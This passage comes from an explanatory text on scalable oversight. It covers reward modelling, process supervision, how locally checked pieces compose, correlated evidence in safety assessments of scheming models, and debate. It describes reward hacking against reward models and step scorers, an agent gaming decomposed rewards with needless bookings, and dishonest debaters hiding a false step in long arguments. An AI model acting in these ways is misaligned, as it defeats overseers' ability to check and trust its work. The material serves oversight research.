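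The finished model answers in one go and may not use the subquestions at all. A supervisor who trained it on parts therefore has to ask separately to see its work in parts. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the person, helped by copies of the model, also inspects the model during training.

### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a method in which people judge work instead of producing it. A *reward model* learns to predict how a person would rate a piece of work. It can then rate far more attempts than the person could, and another model, the agent, learns to produce work that the reward model rates highly. This is useful only if the person can judge the work. In *recursive reward modelling*, agents that have already learned easier tasks help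 the person judge harder ones.

The paper gives the example of training an agent to write fantasy novels. A person would take far too long to read every draft, so one helper summarises the plot, and others check the grammar, follow character development and assess the prose. The person then rates the novel based on their reports. The helpers are trained in the same way, from ratings of their reports.

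In the experiments on iterated amplification, the model copied answers that the team had produced. Here the agent tries to earn a high rating from the team, so it could learn to write a better novel than the team could, as long as the team would recognise one. It could also learn to write novels that look good only in the helpers' reports. The two methods are closely related, and Christiano and colleagues expected many applications of iterated amplification to use rewards instead of imitation.

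Leike and colleagues warn that the helpers have to cover every aspect of the work, because the agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses. If no helper checks for originality, for example, a novel copied from an obscure book would earn a high rating. They suggest having one agent propose how to divide the evaluation and another look for what the proposal leaves out. They also reproduce a result from Atari games in which an agent trained against a fixed reward model kept raising its predicted score while its real score collapsed. The usual remedy is to keep collecting human ratings during training, but they leave open whether mistakes by one generation of helpers would cause larger mistakes in the next.

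### Summaries of whole books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tested this kind of method on novels. Their model, a version of GPT-3, could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. A program cut each book into chunks, and the model summarised each chunk. The model then summarised these summaries in groups, typically of ten to thirteen at first, and repeated the process until one summary remained. For each of these tasks, people wrote an example summary or chose the better of two by the model, and the researchers trained the model on these examples and choices. People had to read only the text that the model was summarising in that task. Having them read whole books would have cost more than fifty times as much per judgement.

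About 5% of the final book summaries were as good as one written by a person. Most included important events, but they often left out important details or missed the broader context. A version of the model that had only imitated people's examples summarised Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* in eight sentences. Two are about a woman called Laura who has cancer, and none mentions that he won an election. Each sentence may well be true to the book. Wu and colleagues could have rewarded the model for the accuracy of single sentences, but they note that such measures are usually further from what people want.

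Some of the omissions may have occurred because training rewarded each summary separately. When the model summarised a chunk, it could see summaries of earlier text but nothing from later chapters, and it earned no reward for keeping a detail that would matter only later, such as the unlocked window in the detective novel. However, dividing the work made mistakes easier to trace, because a reader who doubted a fact in the final summary could follow it through the lower-level summaries to the original passage.

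Current models can read an entire novel at once, so they don't need it split into chunks. But a person who hasn't read the book still has no quick way to tell what a summary has left out.

### Rewarding steps or rewarding answers

A mathematical solution already consists of steps, and a mistake in one is usually visible in the step itself. Suppose the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator $x$, and the fraction equals 2/5. Then $5x = 2(3x - 7)$, so $5x = 6x - 14$ and $x = 14$. Suppose a model instead writes $5x = 6x - 7$ and concludes that $x = 7$. *Outcome supervision*, which checks only the final answer, shows that 7 is wrong but not where the error is. *Process supervision*, which checks each step, locates the error. It can also catch a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning.

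In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared the two. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a model based on GPT-4. The researchers mostly showed them wrong solutions that the current checker had rated highly, and estimated from a smaller simulation that this made each label 2.6 times as useful. The checker learned to estimate the probability that each step was right, and multiplied these probabilities to score the solution. Ten steps at 0.99 give a score of 0.90, but lowering one of them to 0.2 reduces the score to 0.18.

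The researchers had the step checker choose the best of many solutions to each of 500 problems, and its choice was right 78.2% of the time. A checker trained only on final answers did much worse, and was just slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step checker's choices were right 73% of the time, compared with 64% for the answer checker and 61% for a majority vote. Because the two checkers had trained on different solutions, the researchers also ran a smaller comparison that used the same solutions for both methods, with the large step checker providing the labels. Process supervision again did better. An earlier study of school mathematics had found little difference between the two methods.

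Lightman and colleagues did not train the model that wrote the solutions, so they didn't test whether the checker would stay reliable if a model were trained to score well on it. Later papers give reasons to doubt that it would. *VeriGate* (2026) cites evidence that models trained directly on step scores learn to exploit flaws in the scorer without reasoning any better. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that step checkers of this kind typically fail on problems harder than those in the standard sets, and do worse than ordinary language models asked to criticise each step.

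Rewarding outcomes has worked very well where a program can check the answer. DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, learned to plan and to correct itself from rewards for finished solutions, as Mai, Kaczér and colleagues note in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025). Rewarding outcomes may also improve the checking of steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a checker only for correctly predicting whether the final answer is right, and reports that the checker also gets better at judging the steps. The paper's explanation holds only if the steps determine the outcome, which they don't when bad reasoning reaches a right answer.

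Another option is to keep rewarding steps but have a program judge them instead of a model. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the program checks each step against a contract based on the types of its inputs and outputs. Flattery has no effect on this check, but the check covers only what the types express, as with the drone's metres and feet. For AI agents, whose individual actions often have no clearly right answer, the paper notes that researchers have to estimate correctness from the outcome of the whole task.

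So rewarding outcomes is usually safer when a program can check them. No program can check the outcome of a research report or a policy recommendation, and a supervisor may have only judgements of the steps to rely on. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks laboratory protocols, assesses every step and then separately assesses the whole protocol, because steps that are sound individually may not form a sound protocol.

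### Good parts in a bad combination

Training a model on judgements of parts helps with the whole only if a model that does each part well also combines the parts well. Mai and colleagues call this *part-to-complete generalization* and give an example in which it fails. An agent has to book a restaurant that suits a group of friends. It divides the job into asking one friend which restaurants they like, finding a restaurant that everyone likes, and booking a table. A person would approve each of these steps. The agent could ask everyone, find the overlap and book one table. But it could also book a table at every restaurant anyone mentions and look for the overlap afterwards, so it might make 18 bookings if six friends each name three restaurants.

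This matters for a training method that the same paper proposes for tasks too hard for people to judge. A planning model divides the task into parts. A second model, about as capable as a person, solves and judges each part, and people regularly retrain it to keep up with changes in their values. The planner then combines the solutions, and a program checks whether the result is correct. The planner's reward adds the scores for the parts to the score for correctness. Nobody judges whether the combination is acceptable. In the restaurant example, both versions end with a table at a restaurant that everyone likes, so both could earn the maximum reward.

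Mai and colleagues expect the assumption to hold to some extent and propose testing it by *sandwiching*, which uses tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. The model would train on non-experts' feedback on the parts alone, and the researchers would then judge its complete solutions by the experts' standards. The paper suggests tasks in which an AI agent could do real damage, but reports no experiments. The project's web page, *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, also lists whether the assumption holds as a central question. A good result would be encouraging, but it would come from tasks that experts can still judge, and the method is meant for tasks that they can't.

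The paper also argues that dividing a task makes cheating harder, because every part has to pass its own check. The restaurant example suggests otherwise, since the three parts are the same in both versions. One proposed remedy is to restrict how the planner may combine parts, such as by forbidding one loop inside another. That would rule out the 18 bookings, but an agent that books each friend's favourite needs only one loop and still makes six bookings. A second is to avoid very small parts, because they leave more of the reasoning to the combination, which is unchecked. The third is to have the human-level model judge a summary of the complete solution, but the summary "The agent found a restaurant that everyone likes and booked a table there" is true of both versions.

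## When the pieces depend on one another

In the restaurant example, each step was acceptable, but the agent combined them wrongly. Pieces can depend on one another in several ways that local checks miss, and each needs a different remedy. All of them could occur when separate teams design the floors of a twenty-story office building.

If the surveyor records the plot as half a metre too wide and a checker misses the mistake, the designs for the foundations, walls and roof will use the wrong width and still pass their checks, just as running totals would have carried forward an error in the invoices. Errors can spread the same way in AI systems. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) points out that runs of a model that branch from the same opening reasoning are not independent, so ten matching conclusions may all rest on one early mistake.

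A shared definition can be wrong even when every team applies it correctly. If the client's brief counts stairwells as usable floor area, every team can meet its target and the client will still have too little room for desks.

Pieces can also conflict. The ventilation team runs a duct above the fourth-floor ceiling, and the structural team puts a beam in the same place. Both drawings pass, because neither specification settled who could use the space. (Two teams that each rely on the other's unfinished work have a related problem, the circular assumptions described earlier.)

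Some properties belong only to the whole. If each of twenty floors may draw up to 100 kilowatts, together they can draw 2,000 and overload a supply cable that carries 1,500, even though no single floor would. Harm can also be spread across pieces that each look harmless.

Doubts about different pieces may have a common cause. If one laboratory tests the fire doors for all twenty floors of a building in an oven that is cooler than its thermometer shows, the supervisor may receive twenty favourable reports that all overstate the heat the doors withstood. Voting has the same weakness. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated fourteen advisers who were each right 70% of the time and found that a mild correlation between their errors made it about 10,000 times as likely that all fourteen would be wrong.

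The central condition is that every piece meets its specification and the specifications together imply the goal. Each kind of dependence between pieces affects this condition differently.

| Dependence | Effect on the central condition | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited error | One piece fails its specification, and later pieces are right only if it is | Later pieces are wrong in the same direction | Check a piece more thoroughly if many others rely on it |
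| Wrong shared definition | The condition holds, but the written goal isn't what people wanted | Pieces agree with one another but not with a known example | Have someone outside the project test the definition |
| Conflict | The specifications don't ensure that the pieces fit together | Nobody can join the pieces | Give each shared decision to one piece |
| Property of the whole | The specifications don't imply the goal, because it concerns a total or a combination | Nobody can tell from one piece whether the goal is met | Divide a total limit among the pieces, or require a stronger property of each |
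| Common cause of doubt | Each piece only probably meets its specification, and several may fail together | The evidence shares a method, dataset or checker | Add a different method, and account for the shared doubt once |

### Privacy losses add up

Checking each piece separately is enough for some properties but not others. If every floor is free of asbestos, so is the building. But electrical loads add up, so the supervisor has to divide the cable's capacity among the floors and allow each one 75 kilowatts. Privacy is more like the electrical load, because small losses of privacy also add up.

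Suppose a company reports that 12 of its 40 employees took sick leave last month, and reports separately that 11 of the 39 employees outside the legal department did. Ines is the company's only lawyer, so anyone who compares the two reports learns that she took sick leave, although neither report reveals this alone. The counts depend on each other, because once the first is known, the second can only be 11 or 12. *Composition*, a text on the theory of privacy, identifies this kind of dependence as the main obstacle to combining exact counts safely, and proves that they can be combined safely if the dependence is limited.

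*Differential privacy* protects people by adding random noise to what an organisation publishes. A release is within a limit $\varepsilon$ if adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that factor is about 1.105, so a reader learns very little about whether Ines is in the data. If each of ten releases uses fresh noise, the factors multiply:

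$$\underbrace{e^{\varepsilon} \times e^{\varepsilon} \times \dots \times e^{\varepsilon}}_{10} = e^{10\varepsilon}.$$

Ten releases that are each within $\varepsilon$ are therefore only guaranteed to be within $10\varepsilon$ together. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the combined factor is about 2.7. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) explains that several independent private analyses are still private together. The combined guarantee is weaker than the guarantee for each analysis alone.

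Someone who receives the same count a hundred times, with fresh noise each time, can average the answers and remove most of the noise. The company could prevent this by repeating its first noisy answer, but *Why Privacy Needs Composition* explains that an attacker can instead ask many different questions and use linear algebra to work out individual people's data. To answer more questions, the company must therefore either add more noise or accept less privacy.

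Simple addition can overstate the privacy loss when there are many releases. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2018) describes an improved bound, due to Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan, that allows a tiny probability that the guarantee fails. If that probability is one in a million, the improved bound for 500 releases with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ each is about 1.2, compared with 5 from addition. For ten releases at 0.1 each, it is about 1.8, which is worse than the 1 from addition. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2015) derives the exact rate at which the guarantee weakens and shows that some sequences of releases do lose that much privacy.

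A supervisor can still use local checks. To keep ten releases within a total of 1, she allows each team 0.1 and checks each release against that limit. But the teams must use separate noise. If the company added the same random 0.7 to both sick-leave counts, it would publish 12.7 and 11.7, and the difference would again reveal that Ines was ill.

### Two secure systems that leak when connected

For some security properties, no limits on the individual parts are enough, because connecting two parts can create a leak that neither had alone. Daryl McCullough began drawing attention to this problem with *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987). *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (1996), which he wrote with Brackin, Foley and others, gives an example with two systems that handle both secret and public messages.

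System A receives secret messages and also sends its own at unpredictable times. At some point it publicly announces "stop", and then announces whether the total number of secret messages it has received and sent so far is odd or even. This reveals nothing about the incoming secret messages, because an observer can't rule out any sequence of them. For example, someone who sees "odd" can't tell whether an odd number of messages came in, or whether an even number came in and A sent one itself. System B works the same way, except that it waits to receive "stop" instead of announcing it.

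The two systems can be connected so that each sends its secret messages to the other and A's "stop" also stops B. In total, $c$ secret messages pass between them, and another $a$ reach A and $b$ reach B from outside. A announces whether $a + c$ is odd or even, and B does the same for $b + c$. When A is alone, its own messages hide the number coming in. When the systems are connected, the same $c$ hides both $a$ and $b$, so comparing the two announcements cancels it out. If one is "odd" and the other "even", then $a + b$ is odd, so at least one secret message must have come from outside. The two sick-leave counts failed for the same reason, because they shared the same noise.

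This leak is small, but Brackin and colleagues warn that people can combine slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one. Testing the connected systems might not reveal the leak either. The announcements "odd" and "even" look harmless unless the checker knows that they could not have differed without an outside message. The property concerns everything the systems might have done, not just one run. McLean (1996), in *A general theory of composition for a class of “possibilistic” properties*, explains that the standard principle for composing specifications does not cover such properties.

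One remedy is to require each system to have a stronger property, such as McCullough's *restrictiveness*. Among other things, a secret message arriving just before a public input must not change what the public sees afterwards. System B fails because a secret message arriving just before "stop" changes its announcement from odd to even. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990) presents restrictiveness as a property that is preserved when systems are connected. However, supervisors who require it must reject some systems that are secure on their own.

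The other remedy is to restrict the connections. McCullough had conjectured that a related property, noninterference, still holds if the systems don't feed information back to one another, and Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved it.

### How correct studies can add up to a wrong assessment

Combining research results raises the same difficulty, but nobody has an exact description of how the results depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine this problem in a paper published in May 2026. They consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next generation of agents is safe. The research produces an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the new system is not *scheming*, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. If the risk looks low enough, the company deploys the system, which then helps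 assess its successor.

The paper assumes that the agents doing the research are not sabotaging it. The assessment can still be wrong if reviewers overlook mistakes in the studies, or even if every study is correct and states its uncertainty honestly. Suppose ten papers each provide evidence that the new system isn't scheming, and all ten rely on the same theory of why AI systems behave as they do. The risk looks very low if someone treats the papers as independent. But if the theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten is weakened at once, even if each paper openly stated the assumption.

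Bowkis and colleagues trace correlated uncertainty to three sources. Research agents share weights, training data and flaws in the reward signal used to train them. Human reviewers share biases. Studies by either may share assumptions, methods and concepts. Some links are easy to spot, such as two papers that use the same technique to examine a model's internals. Others don't show up when studies are compared in pairs. For example, suppose two fair coins are tossed and there are three claims about the result: the first coin is heads, the second is heads, and the two match. Knowing whether one claim is true doesn't help you predict either of the others, but knowing whether two are true settles the third.

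The links between pieces can also change. Many studies may safely assume that a model can't manipulate its own training, but if a new model learns to do so, those studies all fail at once. A reader of Bowkis and colleagues' summary on the forum LessWrong compared this with the credit models used before 2008. Analysts had estimated the correlation between defaults using data from years when house prices only rose, so the credit models all failed at the same time when prices fell.

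AI agents may make this worse by producing far more studies than people could, and those studies may have more in common. Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't look for. In one hypothetical example, an agent names a test file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the test's purpose to the model under test. If the same agent wrote a hundred tests, the same mistake could spoil them all. A supervisor could ask an agent to pick a few key papers, which would leave fewer correlations to work out, but the assessment would then depend on that agent's judgement of which papers matter.

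Dividing the assessment into parts is of limited help because some parts still need difficult judgement. For example, someone might have to decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to the new system. Experts may disagree, and a wrong answer could undermine the whole assessment. Iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling and similar methods depend on a person being able to judge each part correctly. Bowkis and colleagues think division is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true of safety research. Existing methods also require answers that are easy to recombine, but here each answer is a probability that may be linked to many others.

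The paper suggests several remedies:

- Companies could choose and train human judges more carefully, or use structured discussion. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to help but not to be enough.
- They could train agents on related tasks that are easier to check, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over to designing new ones. The difficulty is confirming that it has, because people can't reliably judge the harder task.
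- Researchers could map the shared assumptions with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram that records how the probability of each claim depends on others. They could also develop new ways to recombine correlated judgements, and test them on questions with known answers.
- Agents could replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture what it found. The score would be how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone.
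- One team could hide errors in a collection of papers while another tries to find them with AI help.

The paper reports no experiments on these proposals. Replacing many studies with a few would reduce the reading but wouldn't remove a shared false assumption. If all the original studies rely on that assumption, the new ones may best predict those studies' conclusions by relying on it too.

### Ten passes

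A calculation shows how much a shared assumption can matter. Suppose the chance that a system is unsafe is 20% before anyone studies it. Each of ten studies passes a safe system 90% of the time and an unsafe one 30% of the time. The system passes all ten. If the studies are independent, the odds that it is unsafe are

$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \left(\frac{0.3}{0.9}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{236{,}196},$$

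so the risk is about 1 in 236,000.

But suppose there is a 10% chance that the method they all use can't tell safe systems from unsafe ones. In that case, an unsafe system also passes each study 90% of the time, and the ten passes are no evidence at all. The odds become

$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \left[0.9 \times \left(\frac{0.3}{0.9}\right)^{10} + 0.1\right] \approx \frac{1}{40},$$

so the risk is about 1 in 41, more than 5,000 times as high. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the method doesn't work.

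| Studies passed | Risk if independent | Risk with a 10% chance of shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 13 | 1 in 11 |
| 3 | 1 in 109 | 1 in 31 |
| 5 | 1 in 973 | 1 in 40 |
| 10 | 1 in 236,197 | 1 in 41 |

The last five studies contribute almost nothing, and another thousand of the same kind would still leave the risk at about 1 in 41.

A commenter on Bowkis and colleagues' summary objected that people will know that AI-generated research is unreliable and will give it less weight. The main harm would then be wasted effort rather than overconfidence. That depends on how people discount the research. Suppose a reviewer of ten studies allows for a 10% chance that the method failed in each one, but treats these failures as independent. Each pass then multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by $0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1 = 0.4$, and ten passes bring the reviewer's estimate of the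 risk to about 1 in 38,000. The reviewer is still far too confident, because the doubt about the method should be applied once, to all ten studies together.

### Adding a different method

The supervisor could split the same effort between two methods, with five studies using each. If each method independently has a 10% chance of being useless and all ten studies pass, the remaining risk is about 1 in 373. But the methods may share an assumption, such as that the system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. If there is also a 2% chance that something makes both methods useless, the risk rises to about 1 in 132.

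Testing the method itself can help just as much. If trials on systems known to be unsafe reduced the chance of shared failure from 10% to 1%, the original ten studies would leave a risk of about 1 in 400.

The same reasoning applies to checkers. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, borrow a model from engineers who study why backup systems fail together. Let $\gamma$ be the chance that a shared weakness makes every checker miss a fault, and $q$ the chance that a checker misses it otherwise. The fault escapes $k$ such checkers with probability

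$$\gamma + (1-\gamma)q^k,$$

which never falls below $\gamma$. If both chances are 10%, one checker misses 19% of faults, two miss 10.9%, and a hundred still miss 10%. Two checkers that are each this good but share no weakness would miss only 3.6%.

That last figure is probably optimistic. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 versions of a program written independently from one specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Even checkers who work independently can find the same cases hard, so a supervisor should treat 3.6% as the best case.

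### Writing down what the evidence shares

A supervisor can state in the argument how the pieces of evidence are linked, instead of guessing. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) give each claim in a safety argument a score for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Eight favourable results and no unfavourable ones give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. A second, independent set of eight favourable results raises the belief to about 0.89. If the two sets depend on each other, their rule averages them and the belief stays at 0.8.

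They also let analysts keep a claim conditional on an assumption and then account for doubts about the assumption once, at a marked point in the argument. The calculation that gave 1 in 41 treated the shared method this way. The result is still only as good as the list of assumptions and the probabilities people assign to them.

Several reports that depend on one another may deserve more weight than one report but less than the same number of independent ones. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested whether language models can weight such reports correctly. Each problem had a hidden yes-or-no answer and two sources that each gave three reports, and every report was right 65% of the time. When the reports from one source were independent, three that agreed were worth three reports. Their worth fell to 1.7 reports at a correlation of 0.3, 1.3 at 0.6,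 and one when they were copies.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probability on nearly all of the 2,976 problems when the prompt stated how strongly the reports were linked. When the prompt only described the link in words, they came that close on 319 and 435 of 998 problems, respectively, though having less information made some of the shortfall unavoidable. Telling them to count each source once, a common precaution, made their answers worse unless the reports were copies. The same instruction helped the weaker Claude Haiku 5.5 when the link was strong but made its answers worse when the link was weak. So strong models can do the arithmetic when told how the evidence is linked, but in a real safety assessment, often nobody knows how it is linked.

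Overlapping evidence complicated an outside review of a published safety argument. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, because that would require both great stealth and awareness of its own situation, and tests suggested it had too little of them. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the argument, as Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They decided not to publish numerical estimates of the strength of the evidence, partly because of this overlap. They also judged that the stealth tests were less independent of one another than their number suggested. They thought the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use.

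The reviewers also questioned the composition rule because severe harm may not require stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than \$460 million after faulty code sent millions of orders to the market within 45 minutes, and nobody had tried to hide anything. Better evidence about stealth would not resolve this objection.

Lists of shared assumptions can also be cumbersome. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant described prototypes of an interface that shows readers which studies share a dataset or an assumption and would therefore fail together, but had not yet found a version worth using. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes calculating the most that each kind of evidence could show, but leaves open how to combine those limits.

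### Dividing the work a second time

A supervisor can also divide the same work in different ways and compare the results. The finance director could have clerks add up the 5,000 invoices by supplier as well as by number. If the two totals differ, someone has probably omitted or repeated an invoice. In the office building, one engineer could follow the water supply through all twenty floors, which the floor teams had no reason to do.

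For research, the second division could be by assumption. For each assumption, the supervisor lists the studies that would no longer count as evidence if it were false, and asks what evidence would remain. In the ten-study example, none would remain if the method failed, which would be obvious without calculating any probabilities. But a second division can't reveal an error that affects both divisions, such as the forgotten discounts.

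### Testing the whole

Testing the finished whole can reveal conflicts that nobody thought to look for. Turning on everything in the office building, for example, would show whether the supply cable can carry the load. A test of the whole is usually worth doing even when every piece has passed its own check. However, it may not show which piece caused a failure, and passing it shows only that the whole works under the conditions tested.

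Some properties, such as the secrecy of the two connected systems, are hard to test this way, and other tests would be dangerous to run. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), Charlie Griffin points out that nobody can safely deploy a misaligned superintelligence, observe the resulting catastrophe and then correct the system.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about part of the problem. He argues that much research on making AI safe looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues reply to such arguments that scientists have often corrected their mistakes by trying ideas and seeing them fail. Both points can be right, because some methods are easier to test in one setting than another. A supervisor can test whether a method detects hidden goals in a small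 model that researchers have trained to have them, and repeat the experiment if it goes wrong. It is harder to test whether the method also works on a much more capable system before anyone relies on it there.

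## Finding one false step in an argument too long to read

Testing the work as a whole can show that something is wrong without showing where. But if two workers give different results, a supervisor can use their disagreement to find one false step without reading the rest.

### Halving a disagreement

Suppose a bank pays two contractors to calculate its customers' balances after 1,048,576 transactions, and their final balances differ. The supervisor asks both for the balances after transaction 524,288. She searches the first half for the error if these differ, and the second half if they match. She then asks for the balances at the middle of that half, and so on. If one contractor went wrong at transaction 700,000, the balances match at 524,288, differ at 786,432 and match at 655,360.

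Since 1,048,576 is $2^{20}$, twenty rounds leave a single transaction, with matching balances before it and different balances after it. The supervisor applies that transaction herself and learns which contractor is wrong. If she had checked twenty transactions at random instead, she would have had about a 1 in 52,000 chance of including it.

Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed this method, called *refereed delegation*, in 2011 for customers who rent computing power from servers they don't trust. *Refereed Learning* (2025) describes such protocols as simpler and much more efficient than those for a single untrusted server. As *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) explains, each server sends a *hash* instead of its full record. A hash is a short fingerprint that in practice changes if anything in the record changes. At the disputed step, a server reveals only the data the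 step uses, with enough further hashes to prove that the data belong to the agreed record.

The method works only if honest workers produce identical records at every midpoint. Two honest contractors who round differently would disagree almost from the start, and two historians writing about the same war would never have matching drafts. At least one worker must also be honest and have done the whole calculation. If both make the same mistake, the supervisor has no dispute to investigate. If they make different mistakes, the supervisor catches one worker and may then accept the other's wrong answer.

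### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) extended this idea to arguments between AI systems. In *debate*, two systems defend their answers to a question and take turns making short statements. A person then judges which system gave the most useful true information, and training rewards the winner.

One example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She has to divide her claim, so she says there are four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the second count. Alice divides it into two primes from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16, and Bob disputes the first count. She then claims one prime in 9–10 and one in 11–12. Bob disputes the first again, and Alice has to claim that 9 is prime. The judge, who until now has only had to add small numbers, divides 9 by 3 and rules for Bob. For primes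 up to 1,048,576, the debate would take twenty rounds.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a debate about code rather than numbers. A worker submits a large change to a program, and a critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The worker traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a step that relies on a library. When the worker cites the library's documentation, the critic replies that it describes a different version. The judge then only has to find out which version the program uses.

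Irving and colleagues proved that in an idealised debate where both sides play perfectly, a judge with little computing time can settle any question that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computer would need an astronomically long time. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the paper presents it as an analogy. For real systems, the method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and the paper says experiments would have to establish that this holds in each setting.

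The judge may need to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which the worker writes down the result of every step and the critic gives the number of one wrong step. The judge reads that number, the step's result and its two inputs. For a calculation of 1,048,576 simple yes-or-no steps, the judge reads 20 bits (answers to yes-or-no questions) for the step number and 3 for the result and inputs, or 23 in total. This too is a theorem about debaters with unlimited computing power.

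### A thousand plausible steps

Bob could refute Alice because he knew how many primes there were in every range. Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* (2020) that critics often lack this kind of knowledge. When they tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could find the mistake. They call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

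Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody has found its factors. A quick test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest worker can still argue that it is by picking a number $X$ and claiming that RSA-2048 has no factor below $X$ and none above it (apart from 1 and itself). The critic knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without making progress on factoring the number.

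Suppose that a worker and a critic, both AI systems, have learned from thousands of past designs that a proposed bridge will sag. Neither can explain this in terms a judge could check. The worker nevertheless presents an argument that the bridge is sound. The argument has 1,000 plausible steps and depends on all of them being true, but exactly one is false, and neither system knows which.

Halving no longer works, because the critic has to guess which block of 500 steps contains the mistake, and then guess again at each further split, about ten times in all. The debate reaches the false step about once in a thousand tries. Otherwise, the judge finds that the disputed step is true, and the worker wins. Training on these verdicts would teach the worker to produce more arguments with mistakes the critic can't locate.

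Random checks would probably miss the false step too, just as a sample of the medicine labels would probably miss a single faulty one. Checking all 1,000 steps works only if the judge almost never makes mistakes. A judge who wrongly rejects 1% of true steps would reject about ten in a sound argument of this length.

The critic could tell the judge, "One of these steps is false, but I don't know which." This would be true, but a dishonest critic could say the same about an argument with 1,000 true steps. A judge who believes such critics will reject every long argument, and one who ignores them will accept obfuscated ones.

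A worker can easily make these arguments by collecting supporting claims that would each probably be true if the conclusion were true, and would otherwise have about an even chance of being true. If the conclusion is false and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is 1 in 1,024, so the argument almost certainly contains a false claim, and the worker doesn't need to know which one.

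Barnes and Christiano looked for signs that would distinguish such arguments from honest ones, but honest arguments were also long and fragile. In two examples, expanding less than half of the honest argument produced 20 to 30 claims, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of the last ones. They concluded that a supervisor can trust an argument only if random checks would find its flaws, either because it is short or because it would take many flaws to make the conclusion false.

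They did find remedies for other dishonest tactics. When a debater exploited an ambiguous statement, the opponent could question a saved copy of that debater, which had no access to anything said later in the debate. This is called *cross-examination*. If every claim was true but the overall impression was misleading, as in the summary of the back-pain trial, the opponent could dispute whether the claims supported the answer.

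### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscated arguments by making the worker write out the complete argument in steps that a person could check. The critic examines every step and points to a false one, and the judge checks only that step. The method is meant for work such as drafting contracts, where a misplaced comma has cost companies millions of dollars.

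"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" proves that an honest debater can always win with only slightly more computation than the written argument requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge makes a fixed number of judgements, however long the argument is. The theorem assumes that the AI systems can accurately predict what a person would decide about any step, and that those decisions are correct.

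If a person could check each of the 1,000 steps about the bridge, the critic can check them all and show the judge the false one. The argument about RSA-2048 also fails, because the worker would have to write out more divisions than any computer could perform. But the rule excludes honest workers who know an answer but can't spell out the reasons. To show that the bridge will sag, the critic would have to turn its experience of thousands of designs into steps that a person could follow.

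A second theorem covers questions on which people disagree. Suppose a worker is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn and must leave out studies with clear flaws. The worker predicts that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in one study. If the critic objects, the supervisor asks a group of people, and the worker wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close to 75%.

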